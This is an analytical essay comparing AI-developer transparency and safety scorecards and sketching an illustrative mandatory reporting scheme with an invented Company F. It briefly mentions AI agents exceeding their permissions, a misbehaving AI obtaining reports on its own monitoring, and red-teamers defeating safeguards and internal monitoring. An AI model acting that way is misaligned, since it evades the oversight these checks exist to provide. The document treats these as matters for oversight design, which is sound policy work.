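About two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the average score came from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies that stayed in the index after 2024 fell by only 6 points on average. The five that left had averaged about 63, while the four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 each.

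Even the 6 points are hard to interpret, because only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and altered the rest, often to make them stricter. Under the old rules, a developer could get a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained the model to have.

Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data. The share of companies that agreed to write a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

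Several companies declined to report, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers left these companies out of the table but scored Anthropic and xAI without a report. Refusing may therefore be the best option for a company that expects a poor score, if the researchers don't consider that company essential. A legal duty to report would remove that option.

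The 2025 edition still seems to be the latest, since the Brazilian business magazine Exame was reporting its results as current in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026). Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

### Whether companies only want to avoid last place

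Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

The top three have more to gain from disclosure because they sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask what went into it. This is why IBM advertises its models as more trustworthy. IBM also had less to lose, since the model that earned 95 points cost about $10 million to build, and a competitor would learn much less from how it was made than from how OpenAI's best model was made.

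The scores from 2023 to 2024 fit the theory. Amazon, which came last in 2023 with 12 points, gained 29, and AI21 Labs, which scored 25, gained 50. Meta and OpenAI, which started near the top, gained 6 and 1. But companies with low scores also had the most questions left to answer, so writing a full report for the first time would have helped them most, whatever their motives.

Later results fit this explanation less well. A company that cared about its rank would presumably not let its score fall from 60 to 31, as Meta did, or from 55 to 18, as Mistral did. The five members of the forum also have other things in common that could put them in the middle even if they ignored the ranking. Several AI developers face copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to describe training data, and large companies have the staff to write the usage and privacy policies that earn points for the period after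 release.

The researchers' explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a pattern among five companies, not anything those companies said or did in response to their rank. The next edition will be a modest test, because xAI and Midjourney can now see that they are last. If they don't try to improve, their fear of coming last can't be very strong.

### How the AI Safety Index turns opinions into grades

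The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and is the fourth edition since November 2024. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. They used public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies.

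Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades within each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

The reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. Suppose a company deserves an A (4.0) for its detailed safety framework but a D (1.0) for enforcement, because nobody has the authority to enforce it. A reviewer who gives the framework three-quarters of the weight arrives at 3.25, roughly a B+. Another who gives enforcement three-quarters arrives at 1.75, roughly a C−. Their average is 2.5, and the company gets a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed or both thought the company deserved a C+.

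This discretion is an advantage over the transparency index because experts can ignore trivial points and penalise a framework that looks complete but commits the company to nothing. But a change in the panel can also change a company's grade. The 2026 edition had one new reviewer and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

Averaging by area also gives indicators unequal weight. Information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks has four, but each area counts for a sixth of the total, so a safety frameworks indicator counts on average two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator.

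| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | 18 |

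The institute seems to round down when it turns the final scores back into letters. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− 2.7, so rounding to the nearest letter would give Anthropic a B− and OpenAI a C+. It would also raise xAI and DeepSeek from an F to a D−. The institute's findings that no company did better than a C+ and that three failed depend on how it rounds. In its text, the institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place and a C in another.

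The institute marks OpenAI's C as a decline from its C+ in the previous edition, but OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02. If five reviewers graded each area, two of them each raising one grade from C to C+ would have been about enough to close the gap. The scores are more informative than the letters, and only large differences in score, such as the one between Google DeepMind and Meta, deserve much attention.

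### What the scorers can see

The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it gives reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have. For example, Google DeepMind and Meta have not published full whistleblower policies, and reviewers could credit them partly for details in their survey answers. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

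A voluntary survey can bring out useful facts, including unflattering ones. In reply to a question that the institute used to assess how companies report incidents to governments, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body. But four of the nine companies left the survey blank, and a company with something worse to admit could do the same.

Both scorecards mostly measure documents. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't try to grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely publish enough about it. The transparency index covers this subject only by checking whether a company describes its security measures. A developer scores 1 for publishing a description, even of measures it neglects, and 0 for publishing nothing, even if its security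 is excellent.

The safety index partly avoids this problem in the area of current harms. Four of its nine indicators there are published tests of how models behave, such as whether they refuse dangerous requests. Using them is closer to the European Commission's test purchases on Temu than to reading a risk assessment. The reviewers still treated good test results as a minimum. They marked companies down for harm outside the tests, such as the sexual images of children that xAI's Grok reportedly produced, and xAI got an F in this area.

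Existential safety was the weakest area, and no company scored above a D+. The reviewers found that even the leading companies had no credible plan to control much more capable systems. Neither survey answers nor tests can confirm this judgement about the future, so the grade depends more than the others on what the reviewers already believed.

### The scorers' own views

The Future of Life Institute describes its mission as "fighting for a human future" and runs public campaigns about AI. One indicator in its scorecard is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Among the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive signed it. Another indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety laws. A company that thinks a ban or a particular law is a bad idea can therefore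 lose marks for its opinion, even if its models are safe.

Some reviewers also have strong public positions. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published with the grades. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It would be hard to find experts on catastrophic AI risk who have no opinion about it, but a panel with more sceptics would probably have given higher grades for existential safety.

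The transparency researchers have outside connections too. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the EU's code of practice, and companies that signed the code scored 11 points higher on average than those that didn't. Wan and colleagues say the code appeared too late to have affected the scores. Kevin Klyman, another of the researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. These connections matter less here than they would on a panel that scores companies by its own judgement, because anyone who doubts that a company earned a point can check its published report against the criteria.

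The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades. The two scorecards have different authors, methods and dates, yet both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of the other five companies that both cover. The main disagreement is over DeepSeek, which gets transparency points for releasing its weights and describing its computing hardware but has no published safety framework. The agreement doesn't prove that the top three are safer, since companies that publish a lot score higher on both scorecards.

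### Whether companies changed after a score

The clearest effect of the transparency index is on what companies publish. In 2024 the average company released new information in its report, and Wan and colleagues say that some companies set up internal procedures for responding. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, and the researchers credit the index for some of these disclosures. The two studies cover different companies, and outsiders don't know whether the weights are any safer.

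Many companies also explained their refusals. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantages for 27 of the 100 questions. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reverse-engineer its models. This is reasonable for some figures, but it doesn't cover everything Google left out. For example, Google said it didn't report its environmental impact because the industry has no standard method for measuring it, which a regulator could fix by choosing one.

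Evidence that the safety index changed conduct is weaker. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026 and published a more detailed safety framework. But the institute mentions approaching legal deadlines and a change of leadership at Meta, either of which could explain the improvement. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, didn't answer the survey.

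The grades also didn't stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The low-scoring hospitals in Wisconsin could improve without falling behind a competitor, but an AI developer that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and a better grade would do little to make up for that.

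There are too few companies for researchers to randomly publish some scores and withhold others, but they could compare questions within each company. If companies disclosed more on the 100 listed questions after each edition, but no more on similar questions that the researchers had recorded and kept off the list, the index would be the most likely reason. That would show whether scoring makes companies publish more, but only someone with access to their systems could find out whether they behave differently.

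## A possible scheme for about ten frontier AI developers

The table compares the schemes described so far. The last column gives the change in conduct that researchers could credit to reporting or comparison.

| Scheme | Companies covered | Kind of item | Who checks | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian pay gaps | About 8,500 private employers | Payroll records, policies | Agency calculates gaps, no routine audit | More employers analysed their pay, no clear change in gaps |
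| British pay gaps | About 10,500 employers | Payroll records | No routine check | Gap about 3 points narrower among staff who stayed |
| Wisconsin hospital ratings | Over 100 hospitals | State records of hospital stays | Employers' cooperative | More improvement work where ratings were public |
| New York heart surgery | 38 hospitals in 2015 | Deaths, adjusted for risk | State, using death records | Surgeons chose healthier patients |
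| US chemical releases | Over 21,000 sites | Mostly estimates | EPA, rarely | Reported releases fell, publication's share unknown |
| English water companies | 9 | Own samples and incident reports | Environment Agency | Unknown |
| US nuclear plants | 26 companies in 2010 | Inspectors' judgements | Industry inspection teams | Unknown |
| Agri Stats | Most large meat processors | Accounting records | Agri Stats | Higher prices, by the government's estimate |
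| EU online platforms | 28 services | Counts, error rates, risk assessments | Auditors paid by the platforms | Unknown |
| State AI safety laws | About 10 | Mostly judgements | Attorneys general, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Too early |
| Private AI scorecards | About 10 | Published documents | Researchers | Some companies published more |

Researchers got their best estimates where they could compare hundreds of companies or thousands of people. With 30 or fewer companies, they mostly couldn't separate a scheme's effect from other changes at the time. Agri Stats is a partial exception, because its reports started and stopped at known dates.

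The scheme below is an illustration. No legislature has proposed it, and the reporting company and its figures are invented.

### Who would report

The scheme uses the two thresholds in California's law: more than 10²⁶ computing operations for a model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53* (2025), the operations include later fine-tuning, and the revenue includes that of companies under common control. A small AI laboratory inside a large group therefore easily exceeds the revenue threshold.

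Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI would almost certainly report. Alibaba, Amazon, ByteDance, Microsoft and NVIDIA earn far more than $500 million, so whether they would report depends on how much computing power they have used, which companies rarely publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation, named ByteDance, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the developers with enough hardware for very large training runs, although its search used a threshold of only 10²⁵ operations. If all five qualify, the scheme would have ten members. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which the private scorecards grade, might fail one of the tests.

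Under the revenue test, a start-up that spent $2 billion on training but sold nothing would escape the full duties, however dangerous its model was. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would avoid this by covering any company that passes the computing test and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A real scheme should probably cover companies that pass either the revenue test or the training-spending test.

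The computing test will also need regular revision. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Raising the threshold would keep the scheme focused on the most capable models, but it would also keep the group of companies small, and comparisons would work better with 30 companies than with ten.

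### Eight indicators and one completed form

The scheme leaves out test scores. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing models become outdated within months. That is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but a figure such as the share of new models that outsiders tested keeps its meaning when the tests change.

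Company F, an invented developer with revenue of $2 billion, files this form.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Result | Type | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New models that outsiders tested before internal use | 2 models | 4 new models | 50% | Record | Public |
| 2. Days from first internal use to a completed risk assessment | 78 days in total | 4 new models | 19.5 days | Record | Public |
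| 3. Changes to training code that a human expert reviewed | 6,300 changes | 9,000 changes | 70% | Record | Public |
| 4. Research computing used by AI agents working unsupervised | 36 million chip-hours | 120 million chip-hours | 30% | Estimate | Regulator |
| 5. Research staff time spent on safety | 90,000 hours | 900,000 hours | 10% | Estimate | Regulator |
| 6. Changes to the safety framework that the company listed one by one | 18 changes | 30 material changes | 60% | Judgement | Public |
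| 7. Agent sessions in which a model exceeded its permissions | 12 sessions | 4 million sessions | 3 per million | Judgement | Regulator and other reporting companies |
| 8. Safeguards that held when outsiders tried to defeat them | 7 safeguards | 10 safeguards | 70% | Judgement | Regulator and other reporting companies |

Much of this list comes from published proposals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes the third indicator among four items that developers should report first. The regulator would receive the form every three months, as it already receives internal-use summaries under SB 53, and would publish the public items once a year.

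The records will be reliable only if "new model" is carefully defined. Developers create many short-lived variants of a model, and Company F could raise its first figure from 50% (2 of 4) to 80% (8 of 10) by counting six minor variants that outsiders had tested quickly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests a workable rule. A model counts if it is riskier than anything the developer has already released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or learned in a way that makes its aims harder to check. Internal use also needs a careful definition. Charnock and colleagues include models that are also on public sale, since a released model can be more dangerous inside the company, where it may have access to the training systems.

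The second indicator needs a rule for when an assessment is complete. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Anthropic ran a 24-hour check before wide internal use. The company could report zero days or several weeks, depending on whether that check counts as the risk assessment. Delaney and colleagues propose a full update within 14 days whenever a new model undermines the developer's earlier case for safety. Company F's four assessments took 0, 9, 21 and 48 days, so two would have missed that deadline. The form should list all four figures, because the average of 19.5 days would not show the 48-day delay.

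The computing figure comes partly from logs, but somebody has to decide which jobs count as unsupervised. Staff time is harder to measure because a researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its usefulness, and two honest managers could split those hours differently. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider the distribution of computing power fairly easy for companies to track and staff time somewhat harder. ARI would accept developers' own estimates, such as the hours of human work that AI replaced, only as a supplement to figures an auditor can check.

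A company that watches its AI agents closely can look worse because it will find more broken rules, just as English water companies with more monitors recorded more spills. The form should therefore also ask what share of sessions the company monitored. A company can look better on the eighth indicator by inviting weak testers, so the regulator should approve them. The sixth indicator is the easiest judgement to check because both versions of the framework are public. Zhu warns that a company could technically meet such a duty by marking every edit without flagging the important ones, so the list should say whether each change strengthens or weakens a commitment.

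The last column follows a principle from *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Under that proposal, developers would receive information about others' risks and safeguards only if they reported their own, and only governments would receive information about how companies build and use their models. This division also helps with competition law, because sharing how many safeguards failed resembles sharing the nuclear operators' safety grades, while sharing computing budgets is closer to what meat processors exchanged.

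### What a false report would cost

Company F's outside testers checked two of its four new models, but it could falsely report three. Suppose the better figure would earn it $10 million in profit from customers who want a developer near the top of the list. If the company cares only about money, lying pays whenever the chance of detection is less than the gain divided by the penalty.

| Penalty | Most that Company F could lose | Chance of detection needed to make lying unprofitable |
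|---|---|---|
| California's cap | $1 million | Lying always pays |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | Lying always pays |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $60 million | 17% |
| California's cap plus repayment of the gain | $11 million | 91% |

California's cap is only 0.05% of Company F's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set a $10 million cap, according to the California State Assembly. Even that would have cancelled out the gain only if detection were certain.

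The real sums might be larger, because a false figure in each of four quarterly filings could count as four violations, but nobody knows yet how a court would count them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), what counts as a violation of a developer's framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". A company may also fear bad publicity more than the fine, and the people who sign a false report risk their careers. But the act's good-faith exception makes a penalty less likely.

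A penalty set as a share of revenue would deter developers far better than a fixed cap. Another option is a deposit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary by the think tank IAPS of a proposal by Kolt and colleagues, describes a voluntary scheme in which developers pay in advance and get the money back gradually for taking part in good faith. A regulator could withhold a deposit of $50 million without having to collect a fine.

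Lawmakers can also reduce the gain from lying. ARI would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect developers that correct their own mistakes. If Company F faced a $5 million fine for admitting that it had tested only two models, its gain from falsely claiming three would rise from $10 million to $15 million.

### Auditors, government testers and staff

An auditor could quickly check the first three indicators by comparing the form with testers' contracts, access logs and code-review records. Cooley (2026), a law firm, describes the Illinois audit duty as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk towards requiring them to show that their processes work. However, under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The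 company makes the redactions itself, although it may remove only certain information, such as trade secrets. In the illustrative scheme, the regulator would get the full report.

The small number of developers also makes auditors dependent on them. An audit firm with three of the ten as clients would lose a third of that business if one left. ARI proposes passing the fees through a fund run by the regulator, limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one developer, and rotating auditors. Such limits may be hard to meet with only ten customers. ARI accepts that no healthy market for these audits exists yet, so government examiners would do all the work at first. Virginia has told officials to study whether independent verification organisations are feasible, according to DLA Piper (2026).

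Government testers can examine the model itself, which makes them the best check on the judgements. ARI wants them to work alongside inspectors modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision teams at the largest banks. Testers could find that a model had passed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and inspectors could find that a promised test had never taken place.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders with good access find real problems. Charnock and colleagues report that a researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways round safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies then strengthened those safeguards. The companies had agreed to these tests, so the results are weaker evidence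 of what testers would find at a company that wanted to hide something.

Staff may know about a false figure before any auditor arrives. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a false figure would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Legislators also dropped contractors from the protections, according to the California State Assembly. The scheme should cover anyone who works on the reported figures, including outside testers, who would know that Company F had claimed a test they never did.

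The three checks work best together. If an audit had a 30% chance of catching Company F, government testers 20% and staff 20%, all independently, the chance that all three would miss the lie would be 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45%. That leaves about a 55% chance of detection, so a penalty of just over $18 million would make the lie unprofitable. With the audit alone, the penalty would have to exceed $33 million. These chances are invented, and in practice the checks wouldn't be fully independent, since a well-forged test record could fool both an auditor and an inspector.

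### One model and ten ranks

The next table ranks ten invented companies on the first indicator. The last two columns show the ranks if outsiders had tested one more or one fewer of Company F's models.

| Company | Models tested | Share | Rank | Rank if F had one more | Rank if F had one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 80% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 75% | 3 | 3= | 3 |
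| D | 2 of 3 | 67% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 3 of 5 | 60% | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| **F** | **2 of 4** | **50%** | **6** | **3=** | **8=** |
| G | 2 of 5 | 40% | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| H | 1 of 3 | 33% | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| I | 1 of 4 | 25% | 9 | 9 | 8= |
| J | 0 of 3 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A single model moves Company F between joint third and joint eighth, and the only cause might be a tester starting a few days late. If F tests one more model, D and E each fall a place without changing anything they do.

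The regulator should therefore publish "2 of 4" and leave out the ranks. Readers could still see that A and J behave very differently, which is about as much as figures this small can show. A total over several years would be better evidence about a company, since 9 of 16 models is a larger sample than 2 of 4. But it would also hide recent changes, so the regulator should publish both the annual and the multi-year counts.

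An overall grade would be worse than eight separate indicators, because the regulator would have to decide how many days of delay equal one failed safeguard. A company could then improve its grade by working on whichever indicator was easiest to change.

### Finding out whether the scheme works

The British method of comparing firms just above and just below the threshold won't work here. Very few companies that train models of this size have revenue near $500 million, and the ones below the threshold are likely to be start-ups with little in common with Google.

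Even if the companies were alike, there would be too few of them for a reliable comparison. Suppose there were five companies in each group, and each one's results typically varied by 20 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the scheme. The two groups' averages would have to differ by nearly 30 points before a researcher could reasonably rule out chance. With 500 companies in each group, a difference of 2.5 points would be enough.

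The regulator could instead follow each company over time. It would collect the figures privately for at least a year before publishing any, so that they could be compared with later ones. The comparison would still be weak evidence that publication caused a change, because a developer's practices may change quickly for other reasons, such as a new model that alarms its staff. Deloitte had the same problem in Australia, even with three years of earlier data.

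Staggering publication would give a fairer test. All ten companies would report privately from the start, and the regulator would draw lots to choose five whose figures it would publish a year before the others'. There are 252 ways to choose five companies from ten, so the probability that every company in the early group would improve more than every company in the late group by luck alone is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. A less clear-cut result could easily be luck, so the test would detect only a large and consistent effect. It would also measure only the effect of publication, since both groups would already be reporting to the regulator. Companies in the early group would probably complain, but a year's difference is a small burden in return for what is likely to be the only randomised evidence available.

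Audit findings could show whether better figures reflect better conduct. If the share of reviewed code changes rises from 70% to 95% while auditors keep finding the same number of missed errors, the reviews have probably become more superficial. Auditors differ in strictness, so two should sometimes examine the same company independently. In a later phase of ARI's plan, government examiners and a private verifier would both examine each developer, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review.

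### How the published proposals compare

Three proposals cover much of the same ground as the illustrative scheme.

| | Anthropic, July 2025 | Charnock and colleagues, April 2026 | ARI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The largest developers, for example those with $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending | Developers that use their own models for sensitive internal work | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in yearly training spending |
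| What they report | A safety framework and a summary of each model's tests | Answers to 15 questions about internal models | A safety framework, plus figures on how far AI does the company's AI research |
| How often | When a model is released or substantially revised | After a significant change, or every 90 days | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change |
| Who sees it | The public | The public gets summaries, regulators and trusted reviewers get details | The government sees the research figures, the public gets safety summaries and combined reports |
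| Who checks | The company certifies itself, and lying is illegal | Left to future work | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones |

Anthropic's proposal came out nearly three months before California's governor signed SB 53, and the two have much in common, including a public framework and a ban on false statements. Anthropic would be one of the companies regulated, so its preference for light and flexible rules isn't surprising. The company deserves some credit for proposing to make its own false statements illegal. But the proposal has no fixed indicators or outside check, so readers could not reliably compare developers or discover a false certification.

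Charnock and colleagues are more specific about what to ask. Besides the human review of training code, they prioritise which worrying behaviours a company watches for, how its internal models differ from its public ones, and what safeguards it applies to the internal models. Only the code-review question has a numerical answer. They admit that outsiders can't easily verify the answers, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because the reports leave a written record. This seems too optimistic, since Southern Water misled its regulators in writing for years, and the record counted against it only after the regulators had begun investigating.

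ARI's plan is the most demanding. The government would set minimum standards for each safety framework and could never lower the level of protection. Officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI emphasises figures about automated research because AI that speeds up AI development could make standards obsolete before the next review. Human oversight may also shrink as automation grows, which would make it harder to start collecting the figures later.

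Because the illustrative scheme sets no safety standards, it would be easier to adopt than ARI's, but a company could also report accurately that outsiders had tested none of its models and then change nothing.

### Objections

Developers worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that figures on computing power could reveal a company's plans, and that a visible shift towards automated research could push its competitors to speed up their own. The scheme therefore keeps those figures with the regulator. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could publish industry-wide totals instead, but with only ten members, each company could subtract its own share and learn a good deal about the others. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the public items, because a competitor gains almost nothing from knowing, for example, that outsiders tested two of Company F's four models.

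Security is a better reason for holding information back. A description of how a company monitors its staff would help a disloyal employee, and Delaney and colleagues point out that a misbehaving AI system might also get hold of the report. They would put information about insider threats in a separate confidential document. The form contains counts, which reveal less than descriptions, but other companies could still learn from "7 of 10 safeguards held" that three failed. The regulator could let a company delay sharing that figure while it repairs the failed safeguards, but only for 90 days, because without a deadline the company might never share it.

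Companies would also try to game the figures, for instance by choosing tests that their models are sure to pass or by no longer looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. To make selective testing harder, the regulator could require developers to register each safety test before running it, so that a missing result would be visible. If companies also had to publish the share of agent sessions they monitor, readers could see when a company had found no incidents because it wasn't looking. The regulator will probably still have to revise some definitions every year or two as companies find new loopholes, and each revision will make it harder to compare one year with the next.

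Some evidence supports the objection that companies will treat the form as a box-ticking exercise. When California began requiring summaries of AI training data, OpenAI posted a short document with broad categories such as "publicly available data", and Google covered services from advertising to YouTube in one brief statement, according to Shen and colleagues. A form that requires two numbers leaves less room for vagueness, but a company could still treat it as a formality. Company F, for example, could raise its code-review figure to 100% by having an engineer approve all 9,000 changes without reading them. ARI would ask whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge each piece of work. An auditor could test that by adding 50 faulty changes to the queue, with the company's permission and a way to remove them, and counting how many the reviewers caught.
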